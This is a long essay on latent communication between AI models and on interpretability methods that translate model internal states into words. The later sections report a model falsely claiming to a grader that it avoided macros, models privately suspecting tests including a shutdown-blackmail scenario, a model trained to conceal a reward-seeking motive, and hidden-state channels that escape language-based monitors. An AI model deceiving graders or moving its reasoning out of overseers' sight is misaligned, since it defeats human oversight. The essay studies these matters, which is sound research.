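Even assuming the reports are accurate, philosophers disagree about what the twins share. In "A Case of Shared Consciousness" (2021), Tom Cochrane argues that they probably share some experiences, so that a single experience of a taste could belong to both of them. The alternative is that signals from Krista's tongue reach both brains and cause two separate experiences. Tatiana's disgust at the ketchup fits either view, because it could be part of a separate experience or her own reaction to a shared one. The location of the bridge slightly favours separate experiences, because the thalamus could pass the same signal to both cortexes, and each would process it, but nobody knows exactly where in the brain an experience occurs.

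In "Introspective Misidentification" (2015), Peter Langland-Hassan argued instead that one twin might be aware of a state that belongs to her sister and mistake it for her own. Dominus describes a possible example of blurred ownership. When the girls were four and each had one sheet of paper, Krista said she had two.

If the reports are right, the twins refute the strongest version of Benzon's argument, that a brain could never use signals from another brain. They also seem to have remained two people with different tastes. But they tell us much less about strangers linked as adults, because their brains developed around the connection from before birth. They also have the same genes, have been in the same room for every event of their lives, and learned the same words at the same time. An implant would give two adults none of this. The twins also can't show how much the bridge reduces misunderstanding,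 because no one can observe how well they would understand each other without it.

### From an AI into a person

An AI sending the warning "about to delete 14 drafts" would have to transmit about 25 bits, at one bit per character. This would take more than 12 minutes over Grau and colleagues' link. With implanted electrodes, it could take about 10 seconds if each touch lasted half a second, conveyed the 1.3 bits of Valle and colleagues' best result, and followed the last without a pause. Nobody has shown that a person could keep up with touches at that rate. Reading the same words on a screen takes about a second.

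For blind people, or people who have lost feeling in their hands, stimulation can provide sensations that a screen can't. For most other people, it would currently add only delay and errors to an AI's message. More electrodes will probably improve the pictures and touches, and an AI that monitors the brain's response could correct some of the errors. These improvements would reduce channel loss, but they would not show the AI whether the person had understood. Judging by the men who were certain about the wrong object, the person may not know either.

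These experiments fall far short of Musk's hope that people will experience an AI's conclusions as their own. The closest is Rao and colleagues' experiment, in which a magnetic coil made the receiver's hand twitch, carrying out another person's decision without the receiver understanding it. An AI could use the same coil to make a person press "confirm" on the deletion of 14 drafts while they were listening to an audiobook.

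## Experiments in which AI models exchange internal states

Engineers can copy any number inside one AI model into another, which nobody can do with thoughts in human brains. Researchers have used this to test latent communication, in which AI models pass each other internal states instead of text. This is usually faster than text, but it is less clear whether the receiving model also understands more, because in some tests it did about as well with a message about a different question as with one about the right question.

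### Capacity and content

The case for latent communication resembles Musk's. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes text as a low-bandwidth medium because one model has to compress its representations into words and the next has to decompress them. A token conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state can occupy 65,536 bits.

A KV cache is larger still. It stores numbers for every token so far, so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it produces a new one. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) gives the dimensions for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba: 36 layers, 8 groups per layer and 128 numbers per group. The cache contains two such sets, called keys and values, so each token takes up 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits.

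These figures measure storage, and the content can be far smaller. A model computes its internal states from the text it has read, and a copy of the model would compute the same states from the same text. If X is a text of n tokens, f(X) is the states that the model computes from it, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) ≤ n log₂ V

The key-value cache a model builds for a text of 100 tokens takes up about 118 million bits, but it can convey at most about 1,700 bits of information to a copy of the same model, because the copy could compute the same cache from the text.

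A different model could get more information from the cache, because the sender's knowledge also affects the states. Information is also lost when a model chooses a word. Suppose an assistant assigns a 55% probability to the user wanting "archive" and 40% to "delete". If it writes "archive", the next assistant can't tell from the word that the decision was close, although the hidden state may contain that information. This is channel loss, but the first assistant could also have expressed its uncertainty in text by writing "archive them, but check first".

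Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that hidden states can be about 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B. They get this ratio by assuming that each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state independently takes one of three values. This is much more conservative than counting all 16 bits of each number, but the ratio is still a measure of capacity and doesn't show that a model uses all those combinations to represent different things.

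### Hidden states through an adapter

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, say that telepathy inspired their system, Interlat. It works like this:

1. A sender writes a plan for a task, such as a chore in a simulated house. The software saves the last layer's hidden state for each token of the plan.
2. A small trained network, called an adapter, converts these states into a form the receiver can use.
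3. The software inserts the converted states into the receiver's input, where the numbers for words would normally go.
4. The receiver carries out the task.

The receiver also needs training. Du and colleagues rewarded it for acting correctly, for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task, and for staying close to what it would do if given the plan in words. To stabilize training, they replaced an opening portion of the message, of random length, with the corresponding words of the plan.

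Removing the adapter reduced the success rate on household tasks from 70% to 4%, even though the sender and receiver were versions of the same model. Without the reward for telling messages apart, the receiver learned to ignore the messages. Evidently, a model that receives a richer message doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

With training, latent communication did slightly better than text on the household tasks. The receiver completed 70.5% of tasks of a familiar kind and 65.4% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 67.1% and 64.9% for a model trained on written plans. With a different receiver, the results on unfamiliar tasks were almost equal, at 70.9% and 70.8%.

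Du and colleagues also trained the sender to compress its message into eight hidden states, which it produced without writing a plan. This cut the time for a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. But on unfamiliar tasks, the receiver succeeded 60.5% of the time with the compressed message and 62.2% with no message. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the compressed message seems to have conveyed nothing useful on those tasks.

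### Copies of one model

Copies of one model can share a KV cache without training. When a language model produces a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and compares it with the key *k* of every earlier token by multiplying them:

score = q · k

The higher a token's score, the more its value contributes to what the layer computes next. Two copies of a model produce queries and keys with the same weights, so one copy's keys work with the other's queries.

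Zou and colleagues built a system called LatentMAS, in which copies of a language model pass on their internal states. In one version, four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input, for up to 80 steps. The software then places that copy's whole cache in front of the next copy's cache.

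Zou and colleagues call this exchange lossless. They prove that the receiver produces the same output as if it had received the sender's output directly as input. The proof also suggests a limit on the benefit, because sharing the cache saves the receiver from processing that input but adds no information to it.

In the case of the folder, the user may have mentioned Monday's deadline early in the conversation. A written instruction to a second assistant could omit the deadline, but the cache would include it, preventing a misunderstanding caused by missing context. Forwarding the conversation as text would do the same, more slowly. Neither method would clarify what the user meant by "tidy up". Two copies of the assistant would probably interpret the phrase the same way, so they could understand each other and still delete the drafts by mistake.

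### Different models

A model may not be able to use a cache from a different model. Suppose the receiver's query is (1, 0) and its own key for the word "archive" is also (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. If the other model's vectors are rotated a quarter turn relative to the receiver's, its key for "archive" is (0, 1) and the score is 0. The receiver would then give no extra weight to the most important word in the message. Models can also differ in their number of layers, how they divide text into tokens and how they record a token's position.

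Khare tested pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape. In each test, one model answered multiple-choice questions using the other's cache in place of its own. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 83% with the cache of the larger Qwen3-8B, close to its usual 87%. But Qwen3-8B fell from 91% to 39% with the smaller model's cache, and two still smaller models fell to about 24%, no better than guessing among four answers. So even closely related models can have incompatible formats.

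Khare then blended the caches, with a number θ between 0 and 1 setting the sender's share:

blended cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

Blending needs no training. On another set of science questions, an even blend raised Qwen3-4B's score from 78.0% to 86.6%, above the 85.0% that Qwen3-8B scored alone. Khare reported the best θ for each test, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. When the smaller model was the sender, text did better than blending on all four sets of questions.

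Cache-to-Cache uses a small trained network to convert one model's cache into a form another model can use. Both models read the same question, and the network combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. Fu and colleagues trained this network on 500,000 texts and left the two models unchanged. The models' caches lay far apart before conversion. Afterward, the sender's cache fell within the region that the receiver normally uses, but filled only part of it. The combined system was on average 3 to 5% more accurate than models communicating through text.

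The receiver in these tests could already see the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also tested receivers that couldn't. They trained their mapping in two stages:

1. Both models read the same text, and the mapping learns to turn the sender's cache into the one that the receiver would have computed for itself.
2. The mapping learns to help the receiver give correct answers, sometimes with the question in view and sometimes without it.

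Qwen3-4B answered 91% of school maths problems correctly without seeing their text, using internal states sent by Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that a learned mapping can convey detailed content between different models. Receivers given only a written message from the sender scored between 19% and 57%, depending on the pair of models. Chen and colleagues note that a generated message that omits details is not equivalent to the original text. The sender could have copied out the problem instead.

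### Comparisons with text

In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models from three families and gave each model only part of the evidence needed for an answer. Their results appear below with some from the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Score with text | Score with internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, familiar household tasks | 67.1 | 70.5 |
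| Du and colleagues, competition maths | 38.4 | 36.9 |
| Zou and colleagues, easy science questions, copies of Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| Khare, science questions, larger model to smaller | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| Khare, science questions, smaller model to larger | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, average of five tests with divided evidence | 48.9 | 52.4 |

Neither text nor the exchange of internal states performs better in every comparison, and the differences in performance are small compared with the difference in capacity. Several of the comparisons also put text at a disadvantage. In Khare's experiment, the sender could write only a one-sentence hint. Liu and colleagues trained their mapping to produce correct answers, but the models that exchanged text had no such training.

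Training can matter a great deal. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, two senders each read a document without knowing the question, and a third model later answered it. The third model gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time when it received converted caches, but only 36% of the time when it received all the documents as text. The text contained all the evidence, so the 20-point difference can't come from evidence that words left out. Chen and colleagues had trained the mapping for this task, which most likely explains the difference.

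The advantage in speed is more consistent. On one set of questions, Fu and colleagues found that the exchange took 1,596 milliseconds with text and 445 with caches, and Liu and colleagues' system was 6.8 times faster than text. The sender saves time because it doesn't write a message one token at a time. The saving is smaller when the receiver's answer is long. Khare's system produced its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, but in that test it finished the whole answer only about 1.5 times sooner.

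Exchanging internal states may be most useful when the sender has no language. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a chess program to a language model through 32 lists of numbers. The language model had to predict the move that a particular kind of player would choose. It was right 45.0% of the time when it received the program's output as text, and 52.7% when it received only the numbers. The chess program may represent features of a position that it cannot put into words. However, the text consisted mainly of the program's best moves, so a fuller description might have helped.

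### Messages from the wrong question

The receiver may score better without having learned anything from the message. The extra numbers might prompt it to answer in a different style, or give it more computation to work with. Researchers can test for this by replacing the message with one that the sender produced for a different question, which has the same form but the wrong content. If the receiver still does as well, the content can't explain the gain.

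In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested LatentMAS by giving the sender facts that the receiver couldn't know or guess. Each fact paired two invented words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four words belonged with a given one. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs with a cache about the relevant pairs, but only about 24%, close to chance, with a cache about irrelevant pairs. The cache can therefore carry content.

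The next tests were ordinary ones, in which the receiver can see the whole question. On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or one from another problem. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with one from another question. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered its medical score by 14.7 points, so comparing only the right cache with zeros would have given the false impression that the cache's content mattered.

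LatentMAS claimed an average gain of 2.8% over text. In all seven of their tests with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a contribution that large from the cache's content. The right cache did give a small advantage of 1.5 points in one test. Their results for another model were less conclusive but didn't show an advantage.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented words to two other systems, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. KVComm sends only about a third of the cache's layers. Its receiver was right 32% of the time with the right message and 23% with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache's receiver was right 23% of the time with either message. Cache-to-Cache's gains on other tests could still be real, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Its mapping was trained on texts that both models could read, so it may never have had to convey a fact that the receiver lacked.

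Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a larger benefit from message content in LatentMAS. On competition maths, messages raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points. Messages taken from other problems raised it by 8.33 points, which leaves 6.67 points for the content of the correct message. But they used only 60 problems, and content's true contribution could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

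In another control, the receiver produced a message for itself, using the same amount of computation. On school maths, this worked about as well as a message from the other copy, so the receiver may have benefited from more time to work on the problem rather than from communication. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same kinds of control for language models that revise a whole passage at once instead of writing one token at a time.

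Du and colleagues included a similar control, in which the receiver got a message from another task. Their main model did slightly worse with that message than with no message, so the gain did depend on content. But they had trained the receiver to treat the wrong message differently, so this result is less surprising than it would be without that training.

The experiments suggest that exchanging internal states improves understanding mainly when the sender knows something the receiver needs, and in those cases text often works too. Cheng and colleagues put the pairs of invented words directly into the receiver's prompt to check that the task was possible. Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly, and one of the other models did better with the text than with the cache.

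### What people can no longer read

When AI models write to each other, a person can read the messages. If one assistant tells another to "delete the 14 drafts", the user or a monitoring program has a chance to stop the deletion. If the models send a KV cache instead, the user and the program see only numbers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to monitor a system and to find out why it failed. They also mention the risk that hidden states could be used to get around safety measures that check language.

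Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows how such a failure might happen. When the receiver got a cache about the wrong pairs of words, about 64% of its answers were the ones that cache implied. An overseer could have noticed that a written message was about the wrong pairs, but with a cache would have seen only the wrong answers.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made a broader argument for keeping AI reasoning in language in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On hard problems they need this text as working memory, so some of their reasoning has to appear in words that a monitor can check for signs of a harmful plan. Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this ability to check, for example by training models to reason in hidden states, and asked them to consider that loss when choosing a design.

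Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues agree that monitoring is imperfect, but an imperfect record can still reveal some bad plans. If models exchange hidden states instead of text, tools that translate those states into words might replace part of the lost record, but people would have to trust the translation.

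A developer could also ask each model to write a summary alongside its cache. Writing it would use some of the time saved, and the receiving model might act on something in the cache that the summary leaves out. When misunderstanding is the main concern, text seems the better choice for copies of one model, because it can carry the same information and people can read it.

### What carries over to people

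People aren't copies of one another, so they can't use the easiest form of latent communication, in which a model exchanges internal states with a copy of itself. Khare's failed swaps support Lupyan and Clark's argument about formats, since two brains are presumably less alike than two Qwen3 models. The learned mappings support the reply that training can overcome the difference, but they needed a great deal of data. Fu and colleagues used 500,000 texts, and recording one person's brain for five seconds per text would take about 690 hours in a scanner.

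Engineers also had complete access to both models, so they could read the whole cache, change any number in the receiver and measure the effect on its answer. Brain recordings capture only a small part of a person's internal state, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests when this would matter. They passed caches between copies of Qwen3-4B and set parts of them to zero. When the receiver was given the maths problem, 10 of the cache's 288 parts were enough for 88% accuracy, compared with 92% for the whole cache. When it wasn't given the problem, accuracy was still low with 150 parts. If brains are similar in this respect, a partial recording might be enough for two people looking at the same folder, but not for one of them to tell the other about a deadline the other doesn't know about.

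The results apply best to a link from a person to an AI, because engineers can retrain the AI. CorText already works somewhat like Interlat, using small networks to convert brain activity into numbers a language model can use. A link into a person's brain would depend on that person learning to use it, and current brain stimulation can't write anything like a whole internal state.

The control with mismatched messages can be used to test any link, including one between human brains. Suppose Bob does better at a task after an implant sends him Alice's brain activity. Researchers should also send him activity recorded while Alice was thinking about something else. If he improves just as much, the implant may be useful to him, but he hasn't learned what Alice was thinking.

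## Experiments that put an AI model's internal states into words

People can't read hidden states or KV caches, and brain stimulation can't deliver them, so researchers have tried to translate a model's internal states into ordinary language. These translations have revealed things the model didn't say, including a mistaken belief about a user, but many of their details are false.

### When a translation is good

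In "Translating Neuralese" (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried to put into words the lists of numbers that programs had learned to send each other in order to cooperate. No dictionary existed for these messages, so the researchers needed a definition of a correct translation that didn't rely on one. They proposed that a list of numbers and a sentence mean the same thing if both leave the listener with the same belief about the speaker's situation.

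Suppose *p* is the listener's belief after receiving the numbers, and *q* is its belief after receiving a sentence instead. The distance between the two beliefs, in bits, is

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where *i* runs over the possible situations. The best translation is the sentence with the smallest distance, averaged over whatever else the listener might know. Here is how two translations might compare if one assistant sent another a hidden state about what the user wants done with the drafts:

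| What the listener receives | Archive | Delete | Leave alone | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0 |
| "Archive the drafts" | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1.13 bits |
| "Probably archive them, but possibly delete them" | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.01 bits |

The shorter sentence names the likeliest option correctly, yet it is a bad translation because it makes the listener far too confident.

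This definition suits the study of misunderstanding because it depends on what the listener comes to believe. It is harder to apply when the listener is a person, whose beliefs nobody can compute. Most hidden states are also steps in a model's own processing rather than messages, so they have no original listener whose belief a translation could reproduce. Newer methods therefore test instead whether another model can rebuild the hidden state from the words.

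### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a program that converts data into a more compact form and then tries to recover the original. In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which the compact form is a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they work:

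1. **Recording.** Software runs a text through the model under study and saves the hidden state *h* for one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. **Verbaliser.** A second copy of the model receives *h* in its prompt, in the place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. **Reconstructor.** A third copy, cut off at the layer the state came from, reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original state.
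4. **Training signal.** The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbaliser earns a larger reward when the error is smaller, so it learns to write descriptions that help the reconstructor.

The researchers report the result as a score:

score = 1 − (average error / average error when always guessing the mean state)

Anthropic's NLAs reached reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the description could score at most 0.

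Training may encourage accurate descriptions because the reconstructor never sees *h*. If the state represents a plan to delete the drafts but the description mentions archiving them, the reconstructor will probably produce the wrong state, and the verbaliser will lose reward. Nobody knows beforehand what the state represents, but this method doesn't require that knowledge.

But the reward doesn't require words to have their usual meanings, so the two copies could develop a private code and still score well. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser when its writing strayed too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while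 the score rose.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. This test can't rule out every code, though, because if the two copies used "archive" to mean deletion, the French translation would preserve the error.

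### What the descriptions revealed

In one of the first tests, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

To test whether this was a real plan, the researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme.

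A second experiment weakens the explanation that the edit simply made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the version of the model that outside developers use.

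The most relevant case involved a real misunderstanding. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model seemed to have taken the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the request had been translated into English but the answer had not. The misunderstanding was obvious from the reply, but the descriptions helped explain why it happened.

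Other descriptions pointed to insincerity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line claiming that it hadn't. According to the descriptions of its internal states, this line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Asking the model for more detail might only have produced a longer false message.

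### Suspicion of being tested

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations, such as one in which an AI discovers that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. A model may behave better if it suspects a test. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but a description of its internal state included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

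Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, although the model's output never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test.

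Because nobody can check these results against what the model really believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its suspicion that it was being tested. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the measured rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests. The rate also moved in the expected direction when they pushed the model's hidden states towards or away from the idea of being tested. This is fairly good evidence that the method detects something related to suspicion.

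Examining 100 tokens instead of 50 would presumably give higher percentages, so 26% is not the probability that the model thought it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the method also found less suspicion of being tested than the model openly expressed, partly because the random tokens often fell outside the passage where the model expressed it. Even tokens right next to such passages had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

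Asking the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question could prompt the model to review the conversation and form a new suspicion. The model might also lie. The verbaliser receives only one hidden state at a time, so it has less material from which to work out its own answer.

Anthropic also tested NLAs in a game. Researchers had trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. Because the auditor was an AI, the result doesn't show how much the NLA's descriptions would help a person.

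### False details

NLAs often invent things. One description of a text about Korean history mentioned a chronicle that the text didn't. In tests on Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details were. If an NLA reported that an assistant was thinking about deleting files, a user could place some trust in that claim. If it added that there were 14 files, the number might well be made up.

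Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for their themes, to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and to confirm anything important by another method. They found that recurring claims were more often true, but they could check only claims about the text the model had read. People most want to know what the model was thinking, and there is no text to check those claims against.

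Some errors may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. It is a complete language model, so it could guess from a hint of Korean history that a famous chronicle would come up. There is a similar doubt about the auditing game, where the model's training had included documents about an invented Oxford study of automated graders, and the verbaliser started as a copy of that model. When a description mentioned the study, the idea could have come from the hidden state or from what the verbaliser had learned. Either would help an auditor discover what the model knew, but only an idea from the hidden state would show what the model was thinking at that moment.

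NLAs also miss some information. In the same game, an NLA trained on a layer near the middle of the model produced terms related to the hidden motive, but one trained on a later layer didn't. Some information may be in a form that no verbaliser can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a secret trigger that researchers have planted in a model. Other tools can detect the trigger, but the model may be unable to describe it.

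Another experiment casts doubt on the central argument that training for reconstruction encourages truthful descriptions. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. They trained one in the usual way and the other from initial summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. The two were almost equally good at reconstruction, scoring 0.70 and 0.68. But another Claude model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's to be true. The first NLA's share had been 21% before the reconstruction training, so the training made its claims less accurate.

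The researchers also tried having every summary end with a call to destroy Carthage. Training quickly removed this sentence, presumably because a sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor tell one state from another. So training seems to remove uninformative statements but not necessarily false ones, since a false statement can still be informative if it varies with the text in a regular way. Most of the false summaries also quoted the end of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good score.

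Anthropic's NLAs aren't necessarily as unreliable, since their descriptions of Opus 4.6 were far more accurate and the share of false claims stayed roughly level during training. But they scored lower on reconstruction than either Qwen NLA, so a high score evidently doesn't prove that a description is true.

### Putting questions to a hidden state

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's hidden state, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Adam Karvonen and colleagues used the name in December 2025 for oracles trained on questions whose answers researchers already know. For example, researchers can tell a model to steer a conversation towards quantum mechanics, record a hidden state from that conversation, and train the oracle to identify the topic from the state alone.

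With an oracle, the user of the shared folder could ask whether the assistant intends to delete any drafts. Asking is more convenient than reading long descriptions, but the user has to think of the question. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 believed that a person writing in English was Russian.

An oracle that extracts nothing useful from the hidden state can still give a plausible reply based on the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently answered that the user had chosen a memorable brand name. The researchers note that they trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made these problems worse.

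### Words a model is poised to say

NLAs and activation oracles both rely on an additional language model, which can make things up. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which uses only calculations on the original model. The lens is designed to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

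Suppose that a tiny change to a hidden state makes the model slightly more likely to write "archive", either immediately or later in the text. In a single text, this could be a peculiarity of the context. If the same change has this effect on average over many texts, it probably corresponds to a general readiness to say "archive". The method therefore works as follows:

1. For each layer, it measures how a small change in each number of the hidden state affects each number in the model's last layer, for the same token and for all later ones.
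2. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J, called a Jacobian, with one row and one column for each number in the hidden state.
3. To read a new hidden state *h*, it calculates W(Jh), where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. A rescaling step comes between the two multiplications.
4. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

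Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout of its hidden states, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" in the hidden states with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar questions, so the model was evidently using many of the unspoken words it was poised to say.

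The readouts also revealed some things that a model did not mention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Its answer omitted them without explanation. The readout at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had detected an attempt to manipulate it. A user who saw only the answer might have thought the model had overlooked the results.

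A list of words conveys much less than a sentence. "Drafts", "archive" and "delete" would show what an assistant was considering, but not whether it meant to archive the drafts before deleting something else or to delete the archive. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some readouts make no sense. Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

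### How much of the state is reportable

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of a hidden state that can be built from a small number of these word directions, usually up to 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states. To measure what this part does, they split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6 to 7% of the variation on average, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to change its answer by swapping in one of these parts from another concept's representation. The new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they swapped the part inside the J-space, but only 5% of the time when they swapped the part outside it.

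The rest of the hidden state also affects the model's output. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. It was still using the information that the passage was Spanish, but could no longer report it.

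A model sometimes uses information that doesn't appear in the reportable part of its internal states. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it.

The experiments show that a model's complete internal state contains a good deal that the model couldn't report. They don't show that this share is exactly 90%, because variation measures how much the numbers change rather than how much they mean, and the lens misses concepts that take several tokens to name. If engineers copied a model's whole hidden state into someone's brain, the person would also receive the processing behind the line breaks.

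This complicates Musk's view that words lose most of a rich and definite thought. Much of what language leaves out may never have been in a form the thinker could express. The most informative discoveries were concepts, such as "spider" and "fake", that the model could have put into words if it had been asked the right question and had answered honestly.

### A comparison with the human brain

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems that people are unaware of, such as those that control posture or recognise faces. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many systems can use it, and this is the information that people can report and reason about.

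Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, compared it with the new findings at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They were particularly struck that nobody had designed the model to have a workspace. It emerged in training, perhaps because any system that has to reason flexibly and report on its reasoning benefits from one.

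They also list differences between the brain and the model. The brain's workspace depends on loops of activity that can keep an idea going, while a language model passes information through its layers only once for each token. The model has no body and keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends. Its J-space seems to hold about six unrelated items at a time, compared with three or four in human working memory, though the two measurements aren't strictly equivalent. The claim that the model has a workspace is about how information flows and doesn't settle whether the model has experiences. Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible consciousness of AI systems, wrote in the same collection that they remain very uncertain whether it does.

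If the theory is right about people, a complete recording of someone's brain would also be mostly activity they couldn't describe. Dehaene and Naccache cite the choice-blindness experiments, in which participants gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, as evidence that people have limited access to their own processing. A device that recorded a person's request to tidy a folder would then have to separate what the person was aware of wanting from the brain's other activity. That other activity might contain useful information about their preferences, but they couldn't confirm that an AI had interpreted it correctly.

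### Whether models can describe themselves

Translation tools would matter less if a model could accurately report its own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this in 2025, using a method called concept injection. He recorded the pattern of hidden states associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

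Lindsey had chosen the concept, so he knew the right answer, unlike researchers in most studies of introspection. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. It almost never claimed to notice a thought when he had added nothing. So the model had some access to its own states, but a user relying on its reports would miss most of them.

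Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this test and got a much higher success rate. The model named the injected concept in most trials, answering "lightning", for example, when they injected the direction for "lightning". However, they had written the start of the model's answer for it, saying that it had noticed a thought, so the model only had to name the thought, not decide whether there was one. When they injected nothing but started the answer in the same way, the model's most likely answer was "elephant".

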